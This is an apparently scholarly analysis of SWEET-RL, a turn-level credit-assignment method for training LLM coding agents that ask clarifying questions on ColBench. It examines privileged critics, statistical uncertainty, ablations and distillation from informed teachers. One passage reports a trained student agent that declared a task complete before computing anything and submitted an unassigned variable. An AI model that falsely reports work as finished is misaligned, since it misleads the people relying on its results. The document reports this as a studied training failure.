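| Does not ask, no bugs, wrong guess | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Does not ask, buggy | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

In all five cases the sum is the reward minus 0.6, the starting value. (Whether rewarding a lucky guess misleads an agent that cannot see *c* is a separate problem.)

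The error doesn't affect the training loss, which uses only the difference between two totals. Both conversations in a pair concern the same task, so their starting values are equal and cancel. The totals differ by 0.4 − (−0.6) = 1, the same as the rewards. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) relies on the same cancellation to derive DPO for individual tokens. The cancellation would fail if the pairs mixed tasks. If one conversation were about an easy task with a starting value of 0.9, and the other about a hard task with a starting value of 0.2, the gap between their totals would be 0.7 smaller or larger than the gap between their rewards.

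The lemma also doesn't imply that training will recover the values in the table. In ColBench, the conversation that passes is always the better one in the pair, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the totals grows. With β set to 1, the true advantages give a loss of about 0.31 for each pass-fail pair, and doubling every score lowers it to 0.13. The scores therefore have no natural scale, but Stage 2 needs only their order.

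### When the user's replies vary

The simulator can answer the same question differently in two conversations. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, show what this adds to the sum. They treat the environment as a second player whose moves also have advantages. The advantage of a reply is the surprise it brings, the same quantity that biases multi-turn DPO. With no discounting, the return of an episode is then

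starting value + the agent's advantages (skill) + the environment's advantages (luck).

To show the size of the luck terms, we can change the example so that the user answers "I don't know" to a quarter of the questions about duplicates, which leaves the agent to guess. The value after a question is 0.8 if the user gives a useful answer and 0.4 if not, or 0.7 on average. The starting value falls to 0.55, and the advantage of asking falls to +0.15. The luck term is +0.1 for a useful answer and −0.3 for an "I don't know".

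Suppose the agent asks the question in two conversations. In one, the user answers and the agent writes correct code. In the other, the user doesn't know, and the agent writes bug-free code based on a wrong guess. The agent's advantages sum to 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35 in the conversation that passes and 0.15 − 0.4 = −0.25 in the one that fails. These sums differ by only 0.6, while the rewards differ by 1. The remaining 0.4 is the difference in luck from the user's reply. Unlike the starting value, it does not cancel when the two conversations are compared.

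SWEET-RL has no separate term for luck, so the critic has to attribute this 0.4 to the agent's messages. The score of the message after the reply can depend on the reply, so the critic may add the same amount to the score of every possible message at that point. This is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking in stage 2. The attribution is harmful if the critic instead credits the wording of the question, as multi-turn DPO can.

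### Why the total does not fix each turn's share

Even with perfectly predictable replies, the loss constrains only the sum of the scores over turns. Suppose the better conversation in a pair needs a total of 3. The loss is the same whether the question gets 2 and the code 1, or the question gets 0 and the code 3, so a single pair can't determine how the total should be divided between them.

More conversations do not remove the ambiguity if the critic can score the same code differently after different histories. In the example, the critic could give 0 to every message in turns 1 and 2, and in turn 3 give +0.4 to passing code and −0.6 to failing code. The totals would match those in the table for all five kinds of conversation, so the loss would be the same for every possible pair. But stage 2 would then treat asking and not asking as equally good, and the agent would learn nothing about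 when to ask.

This could plausibly happen with a critic that has the reference code, because it can compare the submitted program with the reference and predict the test result from the last message alone. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) calls the same difficulty "explaining away". A model uses late information to predict the final return, so earlier actions that caused the return receive no credit.

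In ordinary reinforcement learning, reward can be moved from one step to another without changing which policies are best. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the total reward of every episode stays the same, because an agent that maximizes the total will still choose the same actions. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two sets of rewards as equivalent if they differ only by such a transfer. This guarantee doesn't apply to Stage 2 of SWEET-RL, which compares messages only by their score in the current turn. If credit has moved from the question to the code, Stage 2 doesn't count it when comparing questions.

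### What can settle the division?

Earlier work on return decomposition, the problem of dividing an episode's return among its steps, offers several ways to rule out the wrong divisions. One is to assume that the same action in the same state always has the same expected reward. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study an agent that observes only the total reward of each episode and the states and actions it went through. One total does not generally reveal the individual rewards. But each episode supplies an equation, and least squares can estimate the rewards from many of them:

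minimize Σₖ (*d*ₖ · *r* − total reward of episode *k*)² + λ‖*r*‖²,

where *d*ₖ counts how often each state and action occurred in episode *k*, *r* is the list of unknown rewards, and λ sets a small penalty on large values.

For instance, suppose a question and a piece of code have a total of 3, and the same code without the question has a total of 1, so the question must be worth 2. If the two always occurred together, the data would determine only their sum, and the penalty would split it evenly between them, much as trajectory-level credit does. The error bound that Efroni and colleagues prove is likewise tight for combinations that vary often in the data and loose for those that rarely vary.

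RUDDER instead adds a target in the middle of the episode. It trains a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, to predict the final return at every step. Each step's credit is the change in the prediction. In the three-turn example, a perfect predictor with access to *c* would predict 0.8 after the question, 0.8 after the routine message and 1 after correct code. The credits are therefore 0.8, 0 and 0.2. For a correct guess without the question, the credits are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Asking the question again earns 0.4 more credit than not asking.

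These credits add up to the full reward, as *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) also notes in its restatement of RUDDER, because the first credit includes the starting value of 0.6, which an advantage subtracts. The statement in the SWEET-RL proof would therefore be right for RUDDER's credits, but is wrong for advantages.

To limit explaining away, Arjona-Medina and colleagues feed the network the differences between consecutive states, so that a late state carries less information about what came before. On 52 Atari games, RUDDER learned faster than a PPO baseline in 32 and more slowly in 20, with the clearest gains where rewards came late. The researchers warn that redistributing rewards can also introduce spurious ones. Removing the history would be harder in a conversation, because the value of a question depends on what the user has already said.

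One could also require the scores at each point to average to zero over the policy's messages, as true advantages do. Putting all the credit on the code breaks this rule. After a question, 80% of the programs pass and 20% fail, so their average score would be 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = +0.2. Moving that +0.2 back to the question restores the true advantages. Pan and Schölkopf prove that, with this requirement and a matching one for luck, their squared-error loss has a single best solution, provided that the data include every possible transition. They test their method on simplified Atari games.

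SWEET-RL does not impose this rule directly, but computing its scores from probabilities has a similar effect. The probabilities of all possible messages sum to one, so the trained model cannot make every message more likely than the frozen model does. The log of the probability ratio, averaged over messages drawn from the frozen model, is never above zero. If the frozen model wrote programs of equal length that passed 80% of the time after a question, the critic could not give them an average score of +0.2.

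With limited data, however, this constraint is weak. It covers every message the model could write, but the recordings contain only one message for almost every exact history. The critic can make that message more likely by lowering the probability of messages that never appear in the data, and the loss then gives no sign that the score is too high.

In practice, the critic has to learn this division by generalizing across similar messages that recur in different combinations. At the start of stage 1, the loss pushes up the score of every message in the better conversation and pushes down every score in the worse one, with equal weight on each turn. These pushes cancel for messages equally common in both, such as the routine ones in turn 2, but accumulate for questions, which are more common in the passing conversations.

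Suppose the critic had only two adjustable scores: one for questions, regardless of the history, and one for correct code. Correct code would separate every pass from every fail, so its score would keep growing, and each pair would have less and less influence on the question's score. But pairs in which only the passing conversation contains the question outnumber the opposite kind by six to one, so the question would keep a positive score even though correct code alone explains every result.

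The real critic falls somewhere between this simple version and one that treats every history as new. A question about duplicates in one task resembles questions about sorting or empty lists in others, and a pretrained language model can represent that resemblance. It can also learn from resemblances unrelated to usefulness, such as politeness or length. Zhang therefore classes a critic's scores as proxies until someone checks them against actual continuations. To do this on ColBench, a researcher would return to one history, send the user simulator several of the ranked messages, let the agent finish each conversation many times, and compare the pass rates.

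## What did SWEET-RL achieve on ColBench, and why?

Zhou and colleagues judged the critic mainly by the agent it produced. They gave each trained agent the 1,000 backend test tasks, with Llama-3.1-70B again playing the user, and counted how often the submitted code passed. These are their results from March 2025, for agents of two sizes:

| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
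| None | 22.4% | 35.0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 28.2% | 31.9% |
| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4% | 41.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 45.6% |

SWEET-RL came first at both model sizes. It improved the 8B model by 18 points, but multi-turn DPO, which gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, improved it by 12. Only the remaining 6 points, or 3.8 for the 70B model, are evidence for turn-level credit.

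Rejection fine-tuning made the 70B model slightly worse, probably because it trained the model to imitate conversations recorded from the weaker 8B model.

The main measure on the frontend tasks is win rate, or how often the agent's page is closer to the reference page than a competitor's. SWEET-RL's lead on this measure was also about 6 points.

### How much of the lead could be chance?

A success rate measured on 1,000 tasks has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/1000), which is about 1.5 points for rates near 40%. For the difference between two independent rates, the variances add. The 8B comparison therefore has a standard error of

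√(0.404 × 0.596/1000 + 0.344 × 0.656/1000) ≈ 2.2 points.

The 6.0-point lead is about 2.8 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance if the two agents were equally good. The 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 10 points, so the size of the lead is much less certain than its direction. For the 70B model, the 3.8-point lead is about 1.7 standard errors, and its 95% interval includes zero.

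Both agents attempted the same tasks, so the two samples are not independent. Some tasks are easy for every agent and others are hard for every agent, and comparing the agents task by task removes that shared variation. If the two agents' results had a correlation of 0.4, for example, the leads would be about 3.6 and 2.2 standard errors. The published success rates alone aren't enough to calculate the correlation.

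Training adds random variation that the figures above don't include. A different random seed changes which candidate messages the agent writes and which pairs it trains on. Zhou and colleagues report one result for each method and don't repeat the training with other seeds. If scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the 8B lead would rise to about 3.6 points, and the lead would be only 1.7 standard errors. They tell users of their code to expect a success rate of around 40%, which is reassuring but doesn't show how much results vary between seeds.

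### GPT-4o and newer models

The best-known claim about SWEET-RL is that it enabled an 8-billion-parameter model to match GPT-4o, then one of the strongest commercial models. But the smaller model had trained on tasks from the same generator as the test tasks and on conversations with the same simulated user, while GPT-4o had only the prompt.

The comparison is now dated, but later work has tested newer models on ColBench without training them on it. Kong and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, from October 2026, used GPT-5.4 as the simulated user and gave seven models three attempts at each of 50 test tasks. It reports the share of tasks each model solved at least once, at least twice and all three times. The average of these three shares is the success rate per attempt.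 With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the shares are 32%, 20% and 14%, which gives a success rate of 22%.

| Agent | Simulated user | Unit tests passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 40.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 46.3% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o-mini | 27.2% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4o-mini | 24.2% | 14.0% |
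| MUSE-Glimmer | GPT-5.4 | 78.8% | 46.0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | GPT-5.4 | 77.8% | 39.3% |
| MiniMax-M3 | GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 36.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 70.2% | 35.3% |
| DS-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 | 67.6% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | GPT-5.4 | 45.8% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 44.6% | 22.0% |

SWEET-RL's 40.4% isn't directly comparable to these figures, because the simulator used here comes from a different company and generation. Zhou and colleagues warn that even replacing their 70B simulator with the 8B version may change the results. The success rates in the lower part of the table also have standard errors of about 5 points, because they are based on only 50 tasks.

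The comparison among the seven newer models is fairer, but their ranking is odd. MUSE-Glimmer, an open model from Meta meant to run on a user's own device, beat GPT-5.4 by 24 points, about three standard errors. GPT-5.4 also succeeded about as often as the untrained Llama-3.1-8B did in 2025, although the two are unlikely to be equally good at programming. ColBench scores must therefore depend heavily on something other than programming ability.

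One possible explanation is how many questions the agent asks. GPT-5.4's 300 test conversations contained 1,190 messages from the agent and the user combined, or about four per conversation, even though half of them used a deliberately difficult user. At that length, the agent can ask only one or two questions before giving its code, although the benchmark allows up to ten rounds. Message counts aren't available for the other six models, so this may not explain the difference between them and GPT-5.4.

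Claude-Sonnet-5 passed all the unit tests in 39.3% of attempts, but its unsuccessful programs still passed about 63% of their tests on average. Many of these programs must have been nearly right, as one would expect if the agent had missed a single requirement. But an ordinary bug in a rare case would produce the same pattern.

### What happens when parts of SWEET-RL are removed?

Zhou and colleagues retrained the 8B agent, changing one part of the method at a time. The most informative change was hiding the reference code from the critic, so that it had to score messages from the conversation alone. This lowered the success rate from 40.4% to 31.2%.

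When its critic could not see the hidden requirements, SWEET-RL scored 3.2 points below multi-turn DPO. This version still compared messages turn by turn and drew 16 new candidates at each turn. The gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it is weak evidence that the turn-level method is worse, but it does not support the idea that turn-level credit helps by itself. On ColBench, turn-level credit beat trajectory-level credit only when the critic could see the hidden requirements.

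A critic could learn to reward a helpful question without seeing the reference code. In the three-turn example, asking about duplicates has an advantage of +0.2 whatever the user wants. The critic without the code did learn something, since its agent ended 8.8 points above the untrained model. But it had to learn which questions tend to help from at most a few thousand pairs of conversations, whereas a critic with the code can compare each message directly with what the user wants.

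SWEET-RL scores a message by how much more likely training has made its words. In the second change, Zhou and colleagues replaced this score with a regression head, a new output layer that turns the model's internal state into a single number, which is the usual design for a value function. Success fell to 36.2%. They attribute the drop to the new layer having to be trained from scratch, whereas SWEET-RL's score makes better use of what the language model learned in pretraining.

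This is plausible, but the 4.2-point drop is just under two standard errors. The version with a regression head beat multi-turn DPO by only 1.8 points, less than one standard error. So even with the reference code, a more conventional critic had no clear lead over equal credit.

Removing the division by message length reduced success to 3.6%, below the untrained model's 22.4%. Without the division, length can outweigh content in the critic's ranking, and an agent trained on thousands of such rankings could learn to write long messages rather than to ask or answer well.

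The critic also needs enough data. SWEET-RL did worse than multi-turn DPO with 3,000 training samples and better only with more samples. Multi-turn DPO learns directly from the test results, but SWEET-RL first trains a critic on them, and a poor critic mislabels messages throughout stage 2.

### Did the agent learn to ask better questions?

SWEET-RL and multi-turn DPO differ in their training data as well as in how they assign credit. Multi-turn DPO trains on the recorded messages, while SWEET-RL's second stage trains on newly sampled ones. The new messages could help regardless of how credit is assigned, because an agent usually learns more from its own typical messages than from someone else's.

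For the 8B agent, this difference is smaller than it looks. The recordings came from the same untrained model that writes the candidates in stage 2, so both methods train on text typical of that model, but SWEET-RL has 16 alternatives at each turn instead of one. The extra messages are not enough to produce the gain, because training with a critic that lacked the reference code used the same 16 alternatives and ended below multi-turn DPO. They may still be necessary, since even a good critic can help little without alternatives to choose from.

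The 70B agent allows a rough check of whether fresh text was the main benefit, because its own messages differ from those in the recordings. If it was, SWEET-RL's lead over multi-turn DPO should be larger at 70B than at 8B. The lead was smaller at 70B, 3.8 points compared with 6.0, but the 2.2-point difference is well within the noise.

The reference code matters, but it can help in two different ways. A critic with access to it can identify questions about requirements the user has left out. When several of the 16 candidates are finished programs, the critic can also rank those that match the reference higher. From this ranking, the agent would learn to write better code from whatever it has been told, but it might not learn to ask better questions.

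The success rate can't separate these explanations. In the three-turn example, the agent asks half the time, writes bug-free code 80% of the time and passes 60% of the time. Suppose training raises the probability of asking from 50% to 75% and leaves the coding alone. The pass rate becomes

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70.

Now suppose instead that the agent still asks half the time, but its code is free of bugs 93.3% of the time. The pass rate is

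0.5 × 0.933 + 0.5 × 0.467 = 0.70.

Only the first agent has become a better collaborator, and both gain 10 points.

The agent may also learn to guess better. A single language model generated all of ColBench's functions, so they probably share conventions, such as returning an empty list for empty input. An agent that learns these conventions can meet some hidden requirements without asking about them. This would help on the test tasks, which come from the same source, but not necessarily with a real user.

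Zhou and colleagues' other test of the critic, which used best-of-*N* sampling, has the same problem. In this method, an agent writes *N* candidate messages at each turn and sends the one that a scoring model ranks highest. The test compared SWEET-RL's critic with a value function and a language model prompted to act as a judge. SWEET-RL's critic improved the success rate most. The length and format of a message easily skewed the judge's rankings, even when the judge had the hidden information.

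This is good evidence that the critic's rankings are useful, but the critic also ranks the final programs. In the three-turn example, an agent that never asks still writes a passing program 40% of the time. If it wrote 16 programs and a perfect critic that could see the reference chose among them, the agent would pass more than 99.9% of the time without asking anything.

None of the published experiments separates the effect of better questions from that of better code. The `recognize_tribe` transcripts don't resolve this, since they cover one task and the trained agent passed it without learning the ratio.

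A simple control would leave out the critic. The agent would write 16 programs for each recorded conversation, starting from the point just before the code, and would be trained with DPO to prefer the programs that pass the hidden tests. This would teach coding and guessing but give no credit to any question. It would also take little compute, because it needs no simulated user. If the resulting agent solved about 40% of the test tasks, SWEET-RL's scores for questions would have added little.

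The opposite control would keep the critic but train only on pairs in which both messages are questions. Pairs of a question and a program would need a separate run, since they teach the agent when to stop asking. Any gain from the question-only pairs would be hard to attribute to better coding.

One could also test the agents without further training by having one ask the questions and another write the code. The untrained model would receive the SWEET-RL agent's conversations with the final program removed, and write the program itself. In the example above, the agent that learned to ask more often would keep its 70% pass rate, because the untrained model codes as well as it does. The agent that learned to write cleaner code would fall back to 60%. The reverse swap, in which the trained agent writes code from the untrained model's conversations, would measure how much of the gain came from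 the code. On ColBench, both swaps would use the same 1,000 tasks and hidden tests as the original comparison.

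## Why may the critic see what the agent cannot?

Hiding the reference code from SWEET-RL's critic lowered the agent's ColBench score by about 9 points, so the extra information seems to help. It could also do harm, because the critic scores messages using facts that the agent did not have when it wrote them, and might reward the agent for acting as if it had them. Policy-gradient theory gives a condition under which this does not happen on average.

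### The independence condition

The simplest case is a baseline, the reference score that training subtracts from the terminal reward. Let *z* be any information the baseline uses besides the history *h*. The subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged if *z* is independent of the agent's current message *a* given *h*, meaning that *z* adds no information about *a* once *h* is known. Venkatraman and colleagues state this condition for language models and note that it is sufficient but not necessary.

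The proof is short. Independence lets us split the baseline's contribution to the expected update into two factors:

E[*b*(*h*, *z*) ∇ log π(*a* | *h*) | *h*] = E[*b*(*h*, *z*) | *h*] × E[∇ log π(*a* | *h*) | *h*].

The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible messages sum to one, so the product is zero whatever the baseline is.

The reference code meets the condition because ColBench fixes it before the conversation starts and the agent chooses each message from the history alone. The history may contain clues about the code, since the user's replies depend on it, but the agent's next message adds none. Other conversations about the same task, and their test results, also meet the condition. A leave-one-out baseline is therefore already a simple privileged baseline, as Venkatraman and colleagues point out.

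The critic must not see the test result of the conversation being scored. A baseline equal to *R* would predict the reward perfectly, but every message would then get a credit of *R* − *R* = 0. Replies that come after the message being scored cause the same problem. Suppose the baseline for turn 1 of the three-turn example used the user's reply. A reply about duplicates shows that the agent asked, so the best prediction is 0.8. For any other reply, it is 0.4. The average credit is then 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for asking and 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for not asking, so the agent learns nothing about when to ask. The baseline for turn 2 may use the same reply because it is part of the history by then.

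A privileged baseline is useful because it can predict the reward better, which reduces noise. Suppose an agent that has not asked about duplicates removes them 90% of the time, while users are evenly split. Its chance of passing is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if the user wants them removed and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if not, or 0.4 on average. Bug-free code that removes duplicates then gets these credits:

| Baseline | User wants them removed | User wants them kept | Average | Standard deviation |
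|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| Privileged, 0.72 or 0.08 | +0.28 | −0.08 | +0.1 | 0.18 |

### When the critic's score replaces the reward

SWEET-RL does not subtract its critic's score from the test result. The score takes the place of the test result, so the argument about baselines does not cover it. Zhou and colleagues address this case in Lemma B.2 of their appendix, which states that privileged advantages give the same policy gradient as ordinary ones:

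Σₜ E[*A*(*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *c*) ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)] = Σₜ E[*A*(*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)].

The privileged advantage, *Q*(*h*, *a*, *c*) − *V*(*h*, *c*), averages to *Q*(*h*, *a*) − *V*(*h*) over the reference codes *c* that are still possible given the history and the message. The first term averages to *Q*(*h*, *a*) by definition. The second averages to *V*(*h*) only because the message carries no information about *c* beyond what is in the history, which is the independence condition again. The direction ∇ log π(*a* | *h*) does not involve *c*, so averaging does not change it. Unlike the lemma about sums of advantages, this argument does not require the user's replies to be predictable.

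In the original three-turn example, suppose the agent writes bug-free code that removes duplicates without having asked. The code's privileged advantage is +0.6 when the user wants that and −0.4 when the user does not. The average is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = +0.1,

the same as the ordinary advantage. Each conversation rewards or punishes the agent for luck, but the luck cancels.

The cancellation requires users who make the same request but want different things. ColBench pairs each description with one reference code, so an agent that trains repeatedly on one task can memorize that task's hidden requirement. The lemma remains true, because that agent can infer the requirement from the request alone.

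### A critic that sees only the hidden requirements

The critic needs the conversation as well as the reference code. Robotics researchers often train with critics that see only the true state of a simulator, such as the exact position of every object. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) proves that the value such a critic should learn is generally ill-defined and that, even where it exists, it is generally a biased estimate of the value of the history. The agent's future behavior depends on what it has found out, which the state does not record.

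In the three-turn example, a critic that sees only *c* predicts 0.6 at every turn, because 60% of conversations pass regardless of what the user wants. Many methods compute a turn's credit as the change in the critic's prediction from that turn to the next, so asking and not asking would both get 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. A critic that also sees the history gives asking 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 and not asking 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The bias arises only when the critic's later prediction replaces the reward. Subtracting the constant 0.6 from the actual test result as a baseline would add no bias.

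Baisero and Amato tested the difference on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs per method. In Heaven-Hell, the agent reaches a fork where one branch leads to heaven and the other to hell, and it can learn which is which only by first visiting a priest. The visit plays the same role as a clarifying question. Only the critic with both state and history produced agents that solved the two versions of this task. At the fork, this critic learned to give a higher value to agents that had visited the priest, while the state-only critic gave the same value whether or not they had. The state-only critic was competitive in only one of the eight tasks.

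The bias can also be small. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, trained a small drone to use its camera to catch another drone. Even when a wall could hide the target, a state-only critic performed only marginally worse than one that also received the drone's memory of past images. A chase probably depends less on deliberate information-gathering than Heaven-Hell does, and asking clarifying questions is more like Heaven-Hell.

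The critic's privileged input doesn't have to be the full state. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026) prove in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that any signal that depends on the state leaves the gradient unbiased if the critic also has the history. On ColBench, such a signal could be the hidden tests or a short list of the details missing from the request. In the paper's experiments, which did not involve language models, well-chosen partial signals matched or outperformed the full state.

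Baisero and Amato doubt that the information in the true state helps the critic, arguing that any state drawn at random from those compatible with the history would work equally well. This is correct when the critic's action value replaces the reward, because the true state is itself such a draw. It is wrong when a baseline is subtracted from the actual test result. In the table above, a baseline computed for a randomly drawn user would raise the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.59, whereas one computed from the actual user's wish lowers it to 0.18.

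### Could rankings teach the agent to guess?

SWEET-RL's DPO stage uses only the order of the critic's scores, but the proof of Lemma B.2 depends on their size, since +0.6 and −0.4 have to average to +0.1. SWEET-RL therefore does not follow the gradient in the lemma.

This can favor a guess over a better question. Suppose 70% of users want duplicates removed, and the agent may submit code in turn 1. Of its 16 candidate messages, eight ask about duplicates and eight are bug-free programs that remove them. These are the chances of passing:

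| Message in turn 1 | User wants them removed (70%) | User wants them kept (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Program that removes duplicates | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

Asking the question is better on average, and the policy gradient would favor it. But a perfect privileged critic ranks all eight programs above all eight questions for 70% of users. Every training pair compares a program with a question, so 70% of the pairs train the agent to submit the program.

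DPO can turn such a majority into a strong tendency in the agent. Its loss is lowest when β times the gap between the two messages' log-ratios equals log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With β = 0.1, as in SWEET-RL, training to that point would multiply the odds that the agent writes the program rather than asks the question by nearly 5,000. Zhou and colleagues train the agent for only one pass through the data, so training should stop far short of that point.

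Guessing the most common requirement is sensible when the agent can no longer ask, but harmful when it replaces a question worth asking. On ColBench, this harm is less likely at the start of a conversation, when many details are missing, than later, when only one or two remain open. If five details each had a most common answer that suits 70% of users, a program using all five would be right only 17% of the time, and questions would usually rank above it. When Zhou and colleagues tested models without any conversation, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B solved 6.9% of the tasks and GPT-4o solved 16.2%, so immediate guesses rarely work.

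No published result shows whether SWEET-RL's agent learned to guess in this way. Running the trained agent on the same tasks without a user would help test this. If it solved far more than 6.9%, part of its gain would not depend on asking questions. A possible remedy is to score each candidate against several reference codes that fit the conversation so far, then rank the candidates by their average scores. This would rank the question first for every user in the table, but it would require generating the alternative codes and running the critic several times.

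### Why a teacher with the answer is different

A privileged teacher also sees the hidden requirements, but the agent learns by imitating what the teacher writes. A teacher with the reference code doesn't need to ask about duplicates, so it writes the program straight away, and a student that imitates it perfectly doesn't ask either. Because the student cannot see the code, it can only match how often the teacher makes each choice. With users evenly split on duplicates and 80% of programs free of bugs, the student passes 40% of the time, compared with 60% for the untrained agent in the three-turn example.

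*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes how, in general, a student learns the teacher's policy with the privileged information averaged out. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves an equivalent result for language models under a standard imitation loss. If 70% of users wanted duplicates removed, the ideal student would remove them 70% of the time without ever asking the user.

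*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) gives an example called TigerDoor. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and the student can find out which by listening first. The teacher already knows where the tiger is, so it never listens. The student learns to pick a door at random, for an expected reward of 0.5.

A privileged critic avoids this problem if it predicts the success of an agent that continues without the hidden information. In the three-turn example, that agent passes 80% of the time after asking and 40% otherwise, so asking has value. If the critic predicted how well a fully informed programmer would do, both figures would be 80% and asking would appear worthless. *VASPO* (2026), which combines a privileged teacher with a privileged critic, meets this condition by giving the critic the hidden information but training it to predict the reward earned by a student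 without it. SWEET-RL's recorded conversations also meet the condition, because the agent in them never saw the reference code.

The closest experimental comparison is *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026), in which an agent tries inputs to an unfamiliar function and then describes what it does. There is no user, but choosing an input resembles choosing a question. One version of the agent learned from a teacher that was given the true function. The teacher queried exactly the function's boundary conditions and then stated its conclusion. The student made fewer queries, explored less thoroughly and scored below the untrained model. Only training with a privileged critic, which was also given the function, improved substantially on the untrained model, while training with a critic that lacked the function made the agent worse.

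Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, found a similar failure in agents that write code to call software tools. Their teacher was the same model as the student, with an extra instruction explaining what the task required. In one example, the trained student copied the teacher's two-step structure and confident finish, but it called the wrong tool, declared the task complete before computing anything and submitted a variable it had never assigned. In the worst case, agents trained this way performed worse than the untrained model.

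Some evidence from mathematics suggests that knowing the answer also removes useful hesitation. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that a teacher shown the solution expresses less uncertainty, and that asking it to express more only partly reverses this. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), students of three privileged teachers scored 56%, 56% and 63% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, against a baseline of 66%. Some students wrote phrases such as "the given solution" though they had not been given one. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, ranks the final answer as the riskiest information to give a teacher, and for a coding assistant the final answer is the reference code.

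A teacher with hidden information can still be useful if its task is to choose the next question. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) studies a model that decides which measurement to take before classifying a case. The teacher is given the correct class and uses it to choose the most useful measurement, and the student learns to imitate these choices. The student cannot match the teacher in every case, because the best measurement sometimes depends on information it lacks, but it still learns to gather information because that is all the teacher demonstrates.

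Su and colleagues propose another way to avoid the problem. When most attempts at a task fail, they add the instruction to the agent's prompt, sample new attempts and train on them with ordinary GRPO, keeping the instruction in the prompt. The loss therefore doesn't train an uninformed student to match an informed one. Average scores rose by 7% to 58% relative to plain GRPO. If the agent were talking with a user, the wording of the instruction would matter. An instruction that revealed the user's wish about duplicates would let the agent pass without asking, and training would then reward it for skipping the question. An instruction to ask about duplicates would avoid this.

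### Privileged critics in Sudoku and mathematics

Three other recent papers test privileged critics on language models, but none involves dialogue with a user. In most of their tasks, the critic's extra information is an answer that the agent could in principle work out from the problem, unlike a user's unstated wish.

Venkatraman and colleagues' Sudoku experiment comes closest to a conversation, because the agent fills in one cell per turn and its reward depends on the final outcome. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 hard puzzles and compared three baselines: the group average (which needs no critic), an ordinary critic, and a privileged critic that also saw the solved grid. The privileged critic led to the highest reward, and the ordinary critic did worse than the group average.

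Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that an ordinary critic must solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a partly filled grid can still be completed. A critic that sees the solved grid only has to compare the two. They subtracted the critic's prediction from the actual final reward, so the extra information could help only by reducing noise.

The privileged critic also came first in the other three experiments, which used single-turn reasoning problems. In one, the task was to predict a program's inputs or outputs, and the critic's only extra information was the other three attempts in the group and their rewards. The comparison has two weaknesses. It measures reward during training rather than on a separate test set. Also, the Sudoku runs with a critic used six eight-GPU machines, while those with the group average used four.

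To protect against a poor critic, Venkatraman and colleagues also tried a weighted mixture of an ordinary critic's prediction and the leave-one-out average. The weight starts at zero and adjusts to the mixture that best predicted recent rewards. This beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks they tested, though it fell short of the group average on Sudoku.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on only 1,460 mathematics problems, all of which it could already solve some of the time. Giving the critic the reference answers made the training reward rise faster. The model's score on AIME 2025 also rose faster, but it peaked earlier and then declined as the model overfitted. An unbiased gradient improves the expected reward on the training tasks but doesn't guarantee improvement on new ones.

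With about 40,300 training problems, the reference answers sped up training and improved AIME scores. In a third experiment, a language model graded open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. Showing the critic the rubric made its predictions more accurate but did not improve the agent. ColBench has 10,000 training tasks, a size between those of the two mathematics datasets, so overfitting is a plausible risk, especially if training repeats the same tasks many times.

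*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) also finds that a better critic need not produce a better agent. On mathematics problems, a privileged critic explained 97% of the variation in rewards at the last token of an answer, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic. Yet the accuracy of the trained models differed by at most 0.9 points at every batch size tested. The two critics predicted rewards almost equally well near the start of an answer, and the gap widened towards the end, where a critic with the reference answer can check the result. If the same happens on ColBench, the reference code will mostly improve the critic's judgment of the submitted program. Measuring the critic's accuracy at each turn would show whether the code also helps it judge the agent's earlier questions.

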